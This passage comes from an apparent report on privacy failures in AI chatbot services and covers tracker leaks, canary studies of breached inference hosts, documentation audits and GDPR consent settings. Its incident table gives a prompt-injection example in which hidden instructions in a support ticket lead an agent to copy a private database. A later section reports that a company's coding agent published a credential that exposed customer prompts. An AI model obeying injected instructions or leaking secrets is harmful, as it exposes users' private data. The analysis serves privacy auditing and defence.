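The host's computers must then process the question in readable form. Some hosts offer a confidential mode, which runs the model in a protected part of the hardware to keep anyone else from seeing the request, but this protection can fail. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), an intruder exploited a flaw in the host's model-serving software and on 8 November could have observed requests while one server processed them, including those in confidential mode.

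Copies may remain after the man gets his answer. The host or the chatbot company may log the question to help fix errors or detect abuse, and staff may read it. Mireshghallah and Li quote Google's 2025 notice that human reviewers would "read, annotate, and process" Gemini conversations. If the man deletes his chat, the copies disappear at different times. At that time, Google took up to two months to delete a conversation, kept encrypted backups for up to six months, and kept anything a reviewer had seen for up to three years. A court can also order a company to keep data its users have deleted, as happened to OpenAI.

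Few questions go through all of these steps. A question entered on the website of a company that runs its own model skips the router, the reseller and the outside host. But it may still reach scripts, logs, reviewers and backups, and a test of the model covers only the step that generates the answer.

### Five types of incident

The five types of incident that Mireshghallah and Li distinguish also differ in who may see the data.

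| Type of incident | Example | Who may see the data | Role of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data leakage | A model repeats personal text from its training data | Other users and bystanders | Store of data |
| Direct chat leakage | A host leaves its chat logs open to the internet | Bystanders, courts, thieves | Not directly involved |
| Indirect leakage of chats and context | An attacker hides instructions in a support ticket, and an AI agent copies a private database into the ticket | Attackers | Autonomous agent |
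| Inference of personal attributes | A user has a model work out where someone took an anonymous-looking photograph | Malicious users | Inference engine |
| Aggregation of public facts | A research tool finds the name of someone's cat, a common password-recovery question, in a comment buried in a web page | Malicious users | Search engine |

In a classification of 1,322 AI privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, 48.4% were about training data leakage and 43.6% about direct chat leakage, a combined 92%. Another 2.0% covered leaks through agents, and the remaining 6% or so covered inference and aggregation.

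Papers on privacy failures in which the model plays no part are nearly as numerous as papers on memorisation, but most of them propose cryptographic or decentralised ways of training and running models. Some of these methods could stop hosts from reading prompts if hosts adopted them. They do little to help people whose chats a company already holds in readable form, or who agreed to a notice they did not understand.

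Mireshghallah and Li conclude that researchers have focused on the wrong risks. They think models rarely memorise text that appears only a few times in the original training data, although they consider memorisation during later fine-tuning a serious concern. The paper count alone cannot establish that the focus is wrong, because it measures researchers' attention rather than harm. A type of incident could have few papers because it is rare. Their evidence of harm comes mostly from individual cases, which show that chats leak through routes outside the model but provide little evidence of how widespread the leaks are. Two experiments from 2026 provide more evidence of that.

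### Trackers on chatbot pages

In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) examined the websites of 42 chatbots in May 2026, 25 of them general-purpose and 17 offering help with health, law or education. The researchers opened accounts in a clean browser, accepted any cookie request, and followed the same steps on each site. With the general-purpose chatbots, they asked about the weather in a city, started a second chat to ask for a dentist in a particular neighbourhood, switched between the two chats and left. With the specialised ones, they paired a general question with a sensitive one, such as one about immigration status.

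The researchers recorded everything the browser sent out, then searched the messages to tracking and advertising companies for the exact prompt and the title the chatbot had given the conversation. They left out messages to companies that only supply infrastructure, such as payment processors. They also looked for the email address they had used to register.

| | General-purpose | Health, legal and education | Total |
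|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots tested | 25 | 17 | 42 |
| Sent conversation titles to trackers | 13 | 8 | 21 |
| Sent verbatim prompts to trackers | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Sent titles or prompts, and also the user's email | 11 | 8 | 19 |
| Sent the email and the conversation to the same company | 8 | 7 | 15 |

A chat's title can reveal almost as much as the prompt, since chatbots usually generate it by summarising what the user asked. The prompts leaked verbatim included one to a health chatbot that began "I've been feeling really anxious and having trouble sleeping lately". Each time a user submitted a prompt, You.com, a general-purpose service, sent Google an average of 92 messages containing it.

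To find out how the trackers got this text, Bekos and colleagues used a modified browser that logs each operation a script performs to test nine of the general-purpose chatbots that had leaked. The main cause was the page title, which analytics scripts report so that a site's owner can see which pages people visit. On a shop's website, the title might be "Men's Running Shoes". A chatbot site treats each conversation as a separate page and uses the summary of the user's question as its title, so the same scripts report the summary.

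All nine sites leaked a conversation's title when the user reopened it, and six leaked a title or prompt as soon as the user submitted a question. You.com put the prompt in the page's web address, so any tracker that recorded the address would also collect the prompt. On two other sites, a Microsoft tool for replaying visitors' sessions read the prompt directly from the input box. One of those two, Writesonic, also sent a conversation's title to Google Analytics when the user deleted the conversation.

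Testing the models could not have found these leaks, because a model gives the same answer whether or not a script on the page is reading it, and a tester who sends prompts directly to the model never loads the page. The companies fixed the leaks by changing their websites. OpenAI and xAI, the makers of ChatGPT and Grok, removed the trackers while the study was under way, and TheLawGPT changed a tracker's settings after the researchers notified it.

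The positive results are strong evidence, because the researchers saw the text leave the browser. The totals are a less certain guide to chatbots in general, because the team picked popular general-purpose services and a few specialised ones, used free accounts from one location in the United States, and did not test mobile apps. They also accepted all tracking, so they cannot say whether refusing it would have stopped the leaks. Finally, they showed only that companies could connect a conversation to a named person. In six of the eight general-purpose cases where one company received both the conversation and the person's identity, the two arrived together or shared an identifier, but outsiders could not see whether the company had connected them.

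Whether the leaks wronged anyone depends partly on what users had agreed to. Several of the sites' privacy notices stated that the company did not sell or share user data for targeted advertising. Others disclosed that analytics tools collected page views and clicks, but didn't mention that a page view on a chatbot site can contain the subject of a conversation. A person who agrees to have their page views counted has not agreed to tell Google about their anxiety, so these flows look improper by the standard of contextual integrity, even where the notice was technically accurate. Bekos and colleagues think the companies may not have fully understood what the trackers collected. If so, this was a process failure, because somebody added a standard tool to an unusual kind of website without checking what it would collect.

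### Bait in two million prompts

Researchers can watch trackers run in the user's browser, but it is harder to see what happens to a prompt once it reaches a company's servers. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how Moore's team at Dragos worked around this limit by planting canaries in prompts instead of in training data.

From July to November 2026, the team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. As Constantin (2026) explains in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, each prompt contained unique web links and working login details, including keys to empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts. Because these details existed nowhere else, if anyone tried one of the keys, the team could trace it to the prompt it came from.

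Attackers had broken into at least three hosts, the earliest in mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers copied every request the team sent during a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tried some of the keys within hours, and the keys eventually turned up in tens of thousands of calls to AWS. Real customers were using the same hosts, so Dragos concluded that the attackers had almost certainly copied those customers' prompts too.

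The number of prompts mattered because the windows were short. Suppose a thief copies traffic for a total of six hours over 150 days. A single prompt sent at a random time has a 1 in 600 chance of falling in those hours. Someone who sent one prompt a day would have about a 22% chance (1 − (599/600)¹⁵⁰) of having at least one stolen, and would find out only if the thief used the bait.

Other leaks required no break-in. One marketplace sent each request to the reseller with the lowest price, and any reseller who turned on logging could read and keep customers' prompts. The resellers the team traced appeared to be private individuals on home internet connections, who tried the bait passwords on the team's test servers one at a time.

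The team also tested whether privacy settings had any effect. Some services offer zero data retention, a promise not to store prompts and answers after serving a request. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* reports that one Chinese AI lab's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts the team sent to its models. Among requests marked for zero retention or no data collection, the figure was about two-thirds, so the marking seems to have given no protection.

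An opened link is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than an attempt to use a key, because software often opens links automatically. Large US providers also returned to open links after a request. But even an automatic visit means a system extracted part of the prompt and used it, possibly after the provider had promised to delete it.

OpenRouter, which routes customers' requests to many of these hosts, responded in November. It announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three hosts and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, each of which is one host's connection to one model. Some of these withdrawals were precautions. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

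A test of the models would have missed these failures too. Many of the models on such services are open, so anyone can download and run them, and several hosts may offer the same one. A tester would get much the same answers from a host with an intruder as from a host without one. The choice of host can therefore matter as much to users as the choice of model, and somebody else often makes it for them. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that a breach at the host Fireworks AI had exposed some people's chats with the AI assistant in Notion, the notes and documents app they had signed up for.

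### Chats in public view

Chats have also leaked because a company left them publicly accessible. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a major Chinese AI developer, exposed on the internet. Mireshghallah and Li recount that it contained more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys, and that a visitor could take full control of it. Prompting DeepSeek's model would not have revealed the leak, because strangers could read the logs whether or not the model had been trained on them.

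Another case from 2025 involved no security flaw. ChatGPT lets users share a conversation by creating a link to it, and Google indexed many of these shared conversations, so strangers could find them in search results. Similarly, more than 370,000 Grok conversations became searchable. A tester might conceivably have found one by asking a model with web search about a particular person, but it would have looked like any other public web page, with no sign that its author had meant it for a few friends.

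Under contextual integrity, sending a link to a friend and publishing a page for search engines are different flows of information. Someone who cares only about secrecy might instead say that the ChatGPT and Grok users gave up their secrets themselves by sharing the conversations. Whether the companies were at fault depends on how clearly the sharing screen explained what would happen. An outsider can check this, at least until the company changes the screen.

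### What outside tests leave unknown

The discoveries so far seem to count against the need for governance audits. University researchers found the trackers, and security companies found the thefts and the open database, all without asking for anyone's files. People inside the companies were worse at finding these failures. In September, staff at the first host that Dragos found to be compromised would have truthfully told an auditor that they knew of no breach. So the fourth premise is wrong if it means that only examining an organisation can reveal failures in its processes, because service tests can reveal some of them, including some that the organisation has missed.

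External tests are much better at detecting possible privacy failures than at explaining them. In November, OpenRouter warned users that third parties might have read prompts they had sent to models made by MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer. The warning was based on a researcher's test links, which somebody or something had opened 40 to 130 hours after the prompts were sent, according to the Korean news report by 송 (2026), *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* summarises the different explanation MiniMax then gave. The company said its security monitoring system had extracted links from some requests, logged them and automatically opened some of them. It found no sign, in the requests it checked, that prompts or answers had gone to third parties.

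Which explanation is right matters a lot to users. If a stranger read the prompts, anyone who had included a password needed to change it at once. If MiniMax's software opened the links, the main wrong was that the company had kept part of some requests marked for zero retention. The visits to the links fit both explanations, so an auditor would have to examine the monitoring system and its logs to decide between them. MiniMax has since deleted the recorded links from those logs, which is good for users but leaves less evidence to check.

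At two of the three breached hosts, the attackers took some requests marked for zero retention. This doesn't prove that the hosts broke their promise and stored the requests, because an intruder can also copy requests as they come in, before there is anything to delete. Constantin quotes Moore: "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." Dragos can't tell from the bait which of these happened, but a customer deciding whether to trust a host again would want to know whether it had lied about retention or only had poor security.

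It is hard to establish from outside how long a privacy failure has lasted, because a test cannot detect anything that happened before it began. Bekos and colleagues observed the trackers for two weeks in May 2026 and could not tell from their recordings when the companies had installed them. The Dragos study started in July, and bait sent then could not have shown that prompts sent in June to Together AI, another host, had been stolen. Together AI later disclosed the theft, which included requests from 24 June, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*.

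Together AI also explained the cause. It had collected samples of customers' prompts while testing its software and stored them in a private online repository. One of its AI coding agents then put a credential for that repository into public code, and an intruder used it to download the samples. An outsider might have noticed the credential, as the intruder presumably did, but would have had to break in to learn what it gave access to.

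In the same disclosure, Together AI said that the samples came from requests to three models, mainly on four dates. Customers could check their own records to see whether they had sent anything sensitive in those requests. The stolen prompts also included five of the researchers' decoys, which prove that a theft took place. But they are weak evidence of how many customers it affected, because an outsider doesn't know what share of the stolen prompts were decoys.

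Like a test of a model, a test of a service proves little when it finds no leak. Dragos could detect a thief only if the thief used the bait. It would have missed someone who copied two million prompts to read about people's illnesses and ignored the passwords. At least three hosts were therefore breached, and those where no one used the bait may also have been breached.

The explanations from MiniMax and Together AI are not audits either, because each company investigated itself after a problem had come to light and chose what to publish. OpenRouter noted that some affected hosts had published nothing. The cases show that the companies held most of the facts about cause, duration and extent, which an independent auditor could in principle have checked. They are much weaker evidence that a routine audit would have prevented the failures. An auditor might well have asked Together AI why samples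 of customers' prompts were in an online repository and who could open it, or asked a chatbot company to list the scripts on its pages, but nobody tested whether such questions would have prevented the failures.

Even investigators with full access to a system sometimes can't determine what data was exposed. NEAR AI investigated the intrusion into its own servers and could list the account details that the intruder had downloaded for about 100 users. But it could report only that the intruder "could also have observed" the requests passing through the server on 8 November.

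## Documentation: tracing personal data through the system

Outsiders could not tell who or what had opened the links sent to MiniMax because the evidence was in the company's own logs. Even an auditor with access to a company's files has to work through many kinds of records, few of which were written with any one person's data in mind.

Suppose a travel company fine-tunes a model on 200,000 old customer emails so that its chatbot will write in the company's style. It also puts the emails in a search index that the chatbot uses to answer questions. In one email, from 2023, a woman asks for a hotel room with space for her wheelchair. An auditor wants to know where that email is now and whether the company should have used it.

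### What each record is for

Dataset documentation describes a collection as a whole, including who gathered it, when and where they got it, what they removed, and what problems they know about. One common form is the datasheet, a standard set of questions that a dataset's makers answer about it. The auditor might learn from the travel company's datasheet that the emails came from the customer-service mailbox and that someone ran a filter to remove names, but the datasheet would not mention the wheelchair.

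Data lineage is a more detailed record of where data came from, how it changed and where it went, ideally for each item. With good lineage, the auditor could look up the 2023 email and find the date it left the mailbox, the version of the filter that processed it, and the training file and index that received copies. AI agents need a longer record. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) propose an auditable chain that runs from the source data through retrieval, inference and decision to the action and its effects, with an entry for each handoff between agents. If the travel company's chatbot passed the wheelchair request to a hotel's booking agent, that entry might be the only record of the handoff.

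The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires most organisations to keep a register of processing activities, a list of what they do with personal data. Each entry gives the purpose, the kinds of people and data involved, the recipients and, where possible, the time limit for erasure. If the travel company's register lists "answering customer enquiries" but not "training a model", the company has probably used the emails for a second purpose without considering whether it was allowed to.

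A register can also be too coarse to help. Kadlecová explains in *How to track AI use and meet GDPR obligations effectively* that organisations can record AI use by tool, category of use or individual use, and that their GDPR duties depend on the purpose, context and risk of a use, not on the tool. A single entry for "the chatbot" would not distinguish training on the emails from searching them.

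Organisations should carry out a data protection impact assessment before they start using the data. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report by Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, defines this as an assessment of how an organisation's planned uses of personal data would affect the protection of that data, where those uses are likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* shows that a full assessment can cover whether training AI on the data is lawful, how long the organisation will keep the data, and how people can see, correct or erase it. The auditor can use the assessment to find out whether anyone at the travel company considered that the emails might reveal disabilities. If the assessment is dated after the launch, it probably had little influence on the design.

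In a summary of its work on AI from 2021 to 2025, the Data Protection Commission reports that most of its engagements with companies led to recommendations. This suggests that companies' own plans often leave something out. However, the regulator is describing its own work, and a recommendation doesn't prove that a product would have harmed anyone.

In a model card, a developer describes a model's intended uses, limits and test results. A system card explains how a larger system works, including the parts around the model. The travel company would probably receive one of these cards from the developer whose model it fine-tuned, but the card would not cover the emails the company added later.

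The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's template covers the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most scraped content. A reader may learn from the summary that a developer scraped a particular forum, but not whether the developer collected a particular person's post.

### Published documents and internal records

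Some of these records are for the public, and others stay inside the organisation unless an auditor or regulator asks for them.

| Record | What an auditor can learn from it | Usual readers | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset documentation | What a collection contains and who made it | Public or internal | A sample of the data |
| Data lineage | The path of one item or batch | Internal | The data at each recorded location |
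| Register of processing activities | Which uses of data the organisation knows about | Internal, and regulators on request | The systems and vendors actually in use |
| Impact assessment | Which risks staff considered, and when | Mostly internal | The launch date and the promised protections |
| Model or system card | What the developer tested and disclosed | Public | Test logs and the version now in service |
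| Public summary of training content | The main sources of training data | Public | The developer's full inventory of sources |

Most readers cannot check a published document, and developers have reasons to keep it vague. Reuel and colleagues note that few developers have adopted datasheets, probably because they worry about disclosing data they may have used unlawfully. Publication still has some value, because a former employee or a regulator can later contradict a specific public statement.

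Internal records are most useful when they contain details that an auditor can compare with something else. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, recommends several such details in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The guidelines suggest that developers who collect training data from the web make an inventory of the data, exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping, and timestamp each item to record when it was current. An auditor can search the scraped files for the excluded sites, but can't check a public statement that a developer "respects website owners" in this way.

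Reuel and colleagues measured how much developers disclose about evaluations. They examined 186 reports that developers issued when releasing models and 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of them produced entirely by outsiders. They scored each source in each of the seven categories: 0 for no reported evaluation, 1 for a vague mention such as "we check for X", 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result and put it in context.

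The 16 developers in the sample scored poorly on privacy. Google's release reports had the highest average, at 1.27. DeepSeek averaged 0.80, Meta 0.50, OpenAI 0.47 and Anthropic 0.11, while six developers, including Mistral and Hugging Face, scored zero. None of the study's 22 releases from the second quarter of 2025 came with a privacy evaluation.

These scores measure reporting rather than protection. Reuel and colleagues did not judge whether the evaluations were sound, and a developer with careful controls could score zero if it published nothing about them. The Allen Institute for AI averaged only 0.17, even though it publishes the training data for its OLMo 2 models and anyone can search that data for their own name. Google's score was more than seven times higher, although people can't search its training data in this way.

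Outside tests can supply some of the information that developers don't report, but only developers can say with authority where training data came from. Reuel and colleagues' ten interviews with people at AI developers suggest why such information is scarce. One person said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Ten interviews are too few to establish how common this attitude is, but if it is common, waiting for developers to volunteer better documentation will not work.

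### Following data forwards and backwards

An auditor can test records by choosing a few items and checking whether the records lead to them. To trace data forwards, the auditor starts where it entered the organisation:

1. Choose an email from the customer-service mailbox itself, since a list supplied by the AI team would omit anything the team had forgotten.
2. Use the lineage records to list every place that should have a copy, such as the export file, the training file, the search index, the backups and any vendor's systems.
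3. Look in each of those places, and also search for the email in places that are not on the list.
4. Check the condition of each copy. If the filter should have removed the woman's name, the name should be gone. If she asked the company to erase the email, the copies should be gone too.

To trace data backwards, the auditor picks a random item from the training file or the search index and looks for its origin. The records should identify the export, website or supplier it came from, the date, and the terms on which the company obtained it.

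Financial auditors similarly trace invoices into the accounts to find missing transactions, and trace entries in the accounts back to invoices to find transactions that never happened.

If a forward trace breaks, the company has lost track of someone's data. Suppose the auditor finds the email in a test database that the lineage does not mention. The company would have missed that copy if the woman had asked for erasure, and it could not have given her a full account of who had her data. It is often less serious when the auditor can't find a recorded copy. Someone may have deleted it without updating the records, though they may also have moved it.

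If a backward trace breaks, the company can't explain where an item it holds came from, so it can't show that it had a lawful basis for using the item or that the person had not opted out. The company may have collected the item properly, but the GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply, so not knowing the item's origin is itself a failure.

Forward and backward traces can each find problems that the other misses. Suppose an employee added a spreadsheet of passport numbers to the search index. A forward trace from the mailbox won't lead to it, but a backward trace from the index might. That backward trace won't find an email that the company removed from the index but left in a vendor's logs.

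Sampling limits what an auditor can conclude from a clean result, as it does in tests of a model. If the auditor traces 60 randomly chosen emails forwards and finds no break, the 95% upper bound on the share of emails with a break is about 5%, or 10,000 of the travel company's 200,000 emails. However, when the auditor does find a break, they can usually tell what caused it. If a script copied one email to a test database, the auditor can look up everything else that the script copied. A leaked sentence in a chatbot's answer is much less useful for finding other leaks.

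Forward tracing also has a limit. Lineage can show that a training run used the email, but training spreads the email's influence across millions or billions of numbers in the model, and an auditor can't tell from inspecting them whether the model retained the detail about the wheelchair. Finding that out requires the memorisation tests described earlier.

### What undocumented data can contain

People who create a dataset may not know what is in it. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) describes how Ayrey's company, Truffle Security, searched every public dataset on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. The company scanned 187 million files for credentials such as passwords and access keys, checked whether they still worked, and found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 datasets.

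Someone pasted computer code into a chatbot, and the code contained a working AWS key connected to a Brazilian lending company. The conversation became part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations, which other people then copied. Ayrey counted about 18 copies of the key. Removing it from the original dataset would have left the other copies in place, so a complete forward trace would have to include them all. The company can at least cancel the key, but there would be no similar fix for someone whose medical history was copied this way.

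Working credentials are easy to count because software can test them by trying to log in. There is no similar test for whether a diagnosis in a forum post is true, so a search for sensitive personal facts would be much harder and less certain. If the makers of thousands of datasets overlooked working keys, which automated tools can detect, they have probably overlooked many personal details too. A datasheet could accurately describe such a dataset as "public code and conversations" without disclosing any keys or personal details it contains.

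The scan does not show how much harm the credentials could have caused. Many gave access to very little data. For one common type of login, the median database size was only 2.8 megabytes, and many of the databases had names that suggested tutorials or hobby projects. By contrast, Ayrey reports that one credential gave access to personal information on an estimated 3.7% of the world's population, but left the details for a later article. Truffle Security sells tools for finding leaked credentials, so it benefits from alarming results, although a working login is fairly strong evidence.

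The scan was an artefact-level test of the datasets, and it found things an auditor would have missed by reading only their documentation. An auditor who checked only whether the documentation existed would have passed a dataset that contained other people's keys.

### When a developer may call a model anonymous

Documentation matters most when a developer says that its model contains no personal data. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so if the claim is true, people have no right to ask the developer to erase what the model learned from their data. In the EDPB's view, a developer that trained a model on unlawfully processed data may still be able to operate it lawfully if the model is truly anonymous. Developers therefore have a strong reason to make the claim, so regulators need a way to check it.

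The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. Ireland's regulator had asked whether such a model always does, and the EDPB answered that it does not, because personal data may remain extractable from the model's parameters. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in its training data, the likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, on purpose or by accident. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model built to supply personal data from its training, such as one fine-tuned to imitate someone's voice, cannot count as anonymous.

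A low average leak rate is not enough, because the conditions apply to every person. Banaei and colleagues found that a document was far easier to detect when the model had trained on it eight times. A model might therefore be safe for nearly everyone and still fail the conditions because of one person whose address appears on many web pages.

The EDPB tells regulators that when a model passes tests against known attacks, this is evidence only that it resists those attacks. It therefore wants regulators to examine documents as well. Ideally, these should include:

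- the impact assessment, or the decision that the developer did not need one, and any advice from its data protection officer;
- the steps the developer took to reduce identification, including specific measures for each source of training data, with the relevant web addresses;
- evidence that the model should resist attacks in theory, such as an analysis of the amount of training data relative to the number of parameters;
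- reports of who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, with the results;
- what the developer told the companies that deploy the model about the remaining risks.

Regulators should also consider whether anyone has audited these measures, for instance by reviewing the code, since a plan for a safe model is useful only if the developer followed it. If a regulator cannot confirm that the measures were effective, perhaps because the records are poor, it can conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if the model would never have leaked anything.

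This is strong official support for combining tests with an examination of the organisation, but the support is legal, and the EDPB offers no evidence that better-documented models leak less. The rules also vary by country. Jameson reports in *Mind the gap* that the expectations Britain's regulator published in October 2026 broadly agree with the EU's but differ on documentation.

The EDPB has since proposed a more detailed test in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The draft takes account of a 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court, *EDPS v SRB*, and explains that the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. For example, a hospital may send extracts from patient records to an independent research institute that cannot link them to patients, although the hospital can. By the same reasoning, a model could be anonymous for a customer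 but not for the developer, which still has the training files. A claim that a model "is anonymous" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies for whom.

The draft also helps to separate what a model reveals about a person from what it infers about people like them. One method compares the inferences someone could draw from two versions of the data, one with the person's record and one without. Suppose a model infers from a woman's symptoms that she has diabetes. The inference comes from general medical patterns if a version trained without her record would make it too, but depends on her data if only the version trained on her record can make it. Differential privacy uses the same comparison. In practice, usually only the developer can run this comparison for a large model, because it requires the training data, the training recipe and a lot of computing power. The EDPB would also accept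 other evidence, such as a direct trace of how the inference came about.

An anonymity claim can also become outdated as extraction techniques improve and more information becomes available to combine with the data, so the EDPB recommends reassessing it periodically. It also advises organisations to keep their anonymisation records, including their tests, after the process is complete. Without these records, a later auditor could not tell which attacks the developer had considered and which are new.

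### Complete documents that are false

A company could have every document on the EDPB's list and all of them could be wrong, even if nobody lied. The person who wrote the register may have described how the system was supposed to work, or an engineer may have added a second index after the impact assessment was finished. OpenRouter's zero-retention labels were a form of documentation, and customers relied on them until the Dragos researchers' bait gave reason to doubt some of them.

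The objection is right about audits in which the auditor only reads documents. It is weaker against tracing, because the auditor also checks the documents against the data. If the records show that the company erased the 2023 email but the auditor finds it in the index, the records are false, however complete they are.

Auditors can also look for evidence that the audited company did not control. A data broker has its own copy of the sales contract, and a cloud company's bills may show that a customer is still paying to store a dataset it says it deleted. The auditor could also send the travel company a canary, an ordinary customer email containing a unique phrase. Some weeks later, the auditor would ask the company to list every place the email had reached, then search for the phrase independently. Any copy missing from the list would be a break in the lineage that the company could not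 have corrected in advance.

A company determined to lie could still defeat these checks. It might keep a second copy of the emails on a server that the auditor doesn't know about, or alter its logs so that they agree with one another. But this takes far more work than writing a false datasheet, and it may require the help of several employees, any of whom could later report it.

If auditors treat every gap as a failure, some staff may learn to write down a plausible source instead of "source unknown". An auditor should prefer an inventory that marks 3% of its items as having no known origin to one that lists an origin for every item but turns out to be wrong when the auditor traces the first ten.

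## Consent systems: whether people's choices take effect

Suppose the woman who emailed the travel company had ticked a box to keep her messages out of AI training, and an auditor then found her email in the training file. The company would have asked her what she wanted and then ignored her answer, which is worse than losing track of her email. The consent system behind the box is supposed to prevent this. How much her choice could prevent depends first on the law that supports it.

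### Consent, opt-outs and legitimate interest

Under the GDPR, an organisation needs a legal basis for using personal data. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), a decision against OpenAI by Italy's privacy regulator, lists the six bases: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, the public interest, and legitimate interests. Disputes about training AI are mostly about consent and legitimate interests.

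Consent means that a person agrees to a specific use beforehand by doing something, such as ticking an empty box. Silence and boxes that the company ticked in advance do not count. The person can withdraw consent at any time.

An organisation relying on legitimate interest doesn't need people's agreement to use their data. It must have a lawful purpose, need the data to achieve it, and weigh that purpose against the effects on the people concerned. They can object, but the organisation may continue if it can show compelling grounds that outweigh theirs.

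An opt-out is a mechanism that lets a person stop a use of data that would otherwise go ahead. It is not a legal basis for that use. Companies that rely on legitimate interest often provide an opt-out so that people can object without having to justify their objection.

The difference between requiring consent and offering an opt-out matters most for people who do nothing. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and 800,000 never touch its privacy settings. A company that needs consent for training has to leave out those 800,000 people's chats, while one that only has to offer an opt-out can use them all.

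In the May 2026 questions and answers that accompany its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google tells European users that its legal basis for using their chats to improve its models is legitimate interests, but that its basis for using their audio is consent. Google can therefore train on a typed question about a rash unless the user turns a setting off, but it can train on a sound recording of the same question only if the user turns a setting on.

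Regulators can also influence which legal basis a company uses. In April 2023, the Garante told OpenAI to stop citing its contract with users as its basis for training on their data, and to rely on consent or legitimate interest instead. OpenAI chose legitimate interest, so it had to give users a way to object. Where no such law applies, a privacy setting may rest only on the company's own terms, which the company can change.

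### People who never see a setting

Many people whose data is in a training dataset have never used the product. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* acknowledges that material from the public internet may include personal data. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says the company has a separate privacy policy for non-users. Anyone can ask Anthropic to delete their data or stop using it, but the company warns that these rights are limited and that acting on requests about training data is complex.

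Part of the difficulty is identifying people who have no account, since a filter can't look them up by account number as it can with users. If a woman called Maria Rossi asks a developer to leave her out, the developer must work out which of thousands of Maria Rossis she is, and may need more personal data from her to do so. A filter that removed every mention of the name would delete other people's posts and still miss posts that refer to her without naming her, such as one about "my neighbour at number 12".

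People's choices are even harder to carry out when someone else typed in their data. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to support his sister through cancer treatment. His account's training setting determines whether her diagnosis is used for training, and she doesn't know the conversation took place. A consent system that covers only account holders can't carry out her choice, however well it works. The company could protect her only by removing such details from everyone's chats or by not training on chats.

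In its 2023 orders, the Garante tried to reach non-users by requiring OpenAI to publish a notice addressed to them, offer people in Italy a tool for objecting to training on data obtained from third parties, and run an information campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. The campaign was necessary because people who don't know that a company has their data have no reason to visit its website. OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, bought advertising space in two newspapers and proposed an educational video. The Garante complained that OpenAI had not agreed the campaign with it first, and later doubted that the revised plans would reach enough people.

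### From the notice to the trained model

For a user, the process starts with a notice. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* quotes a blunt one from Google that began "Humans review some saved chats to improve Google AI." A notice fails if it comes too late or readers can't tell what it means. OpenAI's privacy policy of 14 March 2023 mentioned a legitimate interest in developing its services. The Garante decided that this came too late, more than three months after ChatGPT's launch, and was too vague to tell people that OpenAI trained models on their data.

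The user then has to find the right setting, which may cover less than they expect. ChatGPT's main switch is labeled "Improve the model for everyone". According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, voice mode and the working environments of Codex, the company's coding agent, each have their own controls. Someone who uses ChatGPT without signing in has to choose again in each browser. The exceptions to the main switch also change. In the March 2026 version of OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the exception was Sora, the company's video app.

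Some settings make users give up other features to refuse training. Mireshghallah and Li report that until April 2024, ChatGPT users could not refuse training without also giving up their chat history. Google still combines the two, so turning off its "Keep Activity" setting stops both training and the saving of new chats in the user's history. It also makes some connected apps unavailable. A user who wants a chat history may therefore leave the setting on despite objecting to training.

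A company that stores a user's choice as a yes-or-no flag on the account also needs to record when the user made the choice and what it covers. In the current version of *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations after a user opts out. An auditor would have to ask how OpenAI treats a conversation started before the user opted out and continued afterwards. Anthropic goes further in *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, promising to exclude already stored chats from future training runs as well.

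When engineers assemble training data, a filter should remove the chats of everyone who has opted out. But the filter might use yesterday's copy of the opt-out list and miss people who opted out this morning. Another team might have made its own export of the chats before the filter existed. Users wouldn't see either mistake, because their screens would still show the setting as off.

Deleting a chat doesn't always delete copies made earlier. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers, so those copies remain when users delete their activity. OpenAI deletes chats within 30 days of a user clearing them, unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account. Removing the account details makes it harder for a reviewer to learn whose chat it is, but the company may then be unable to find the chat when its author wants it deleted.

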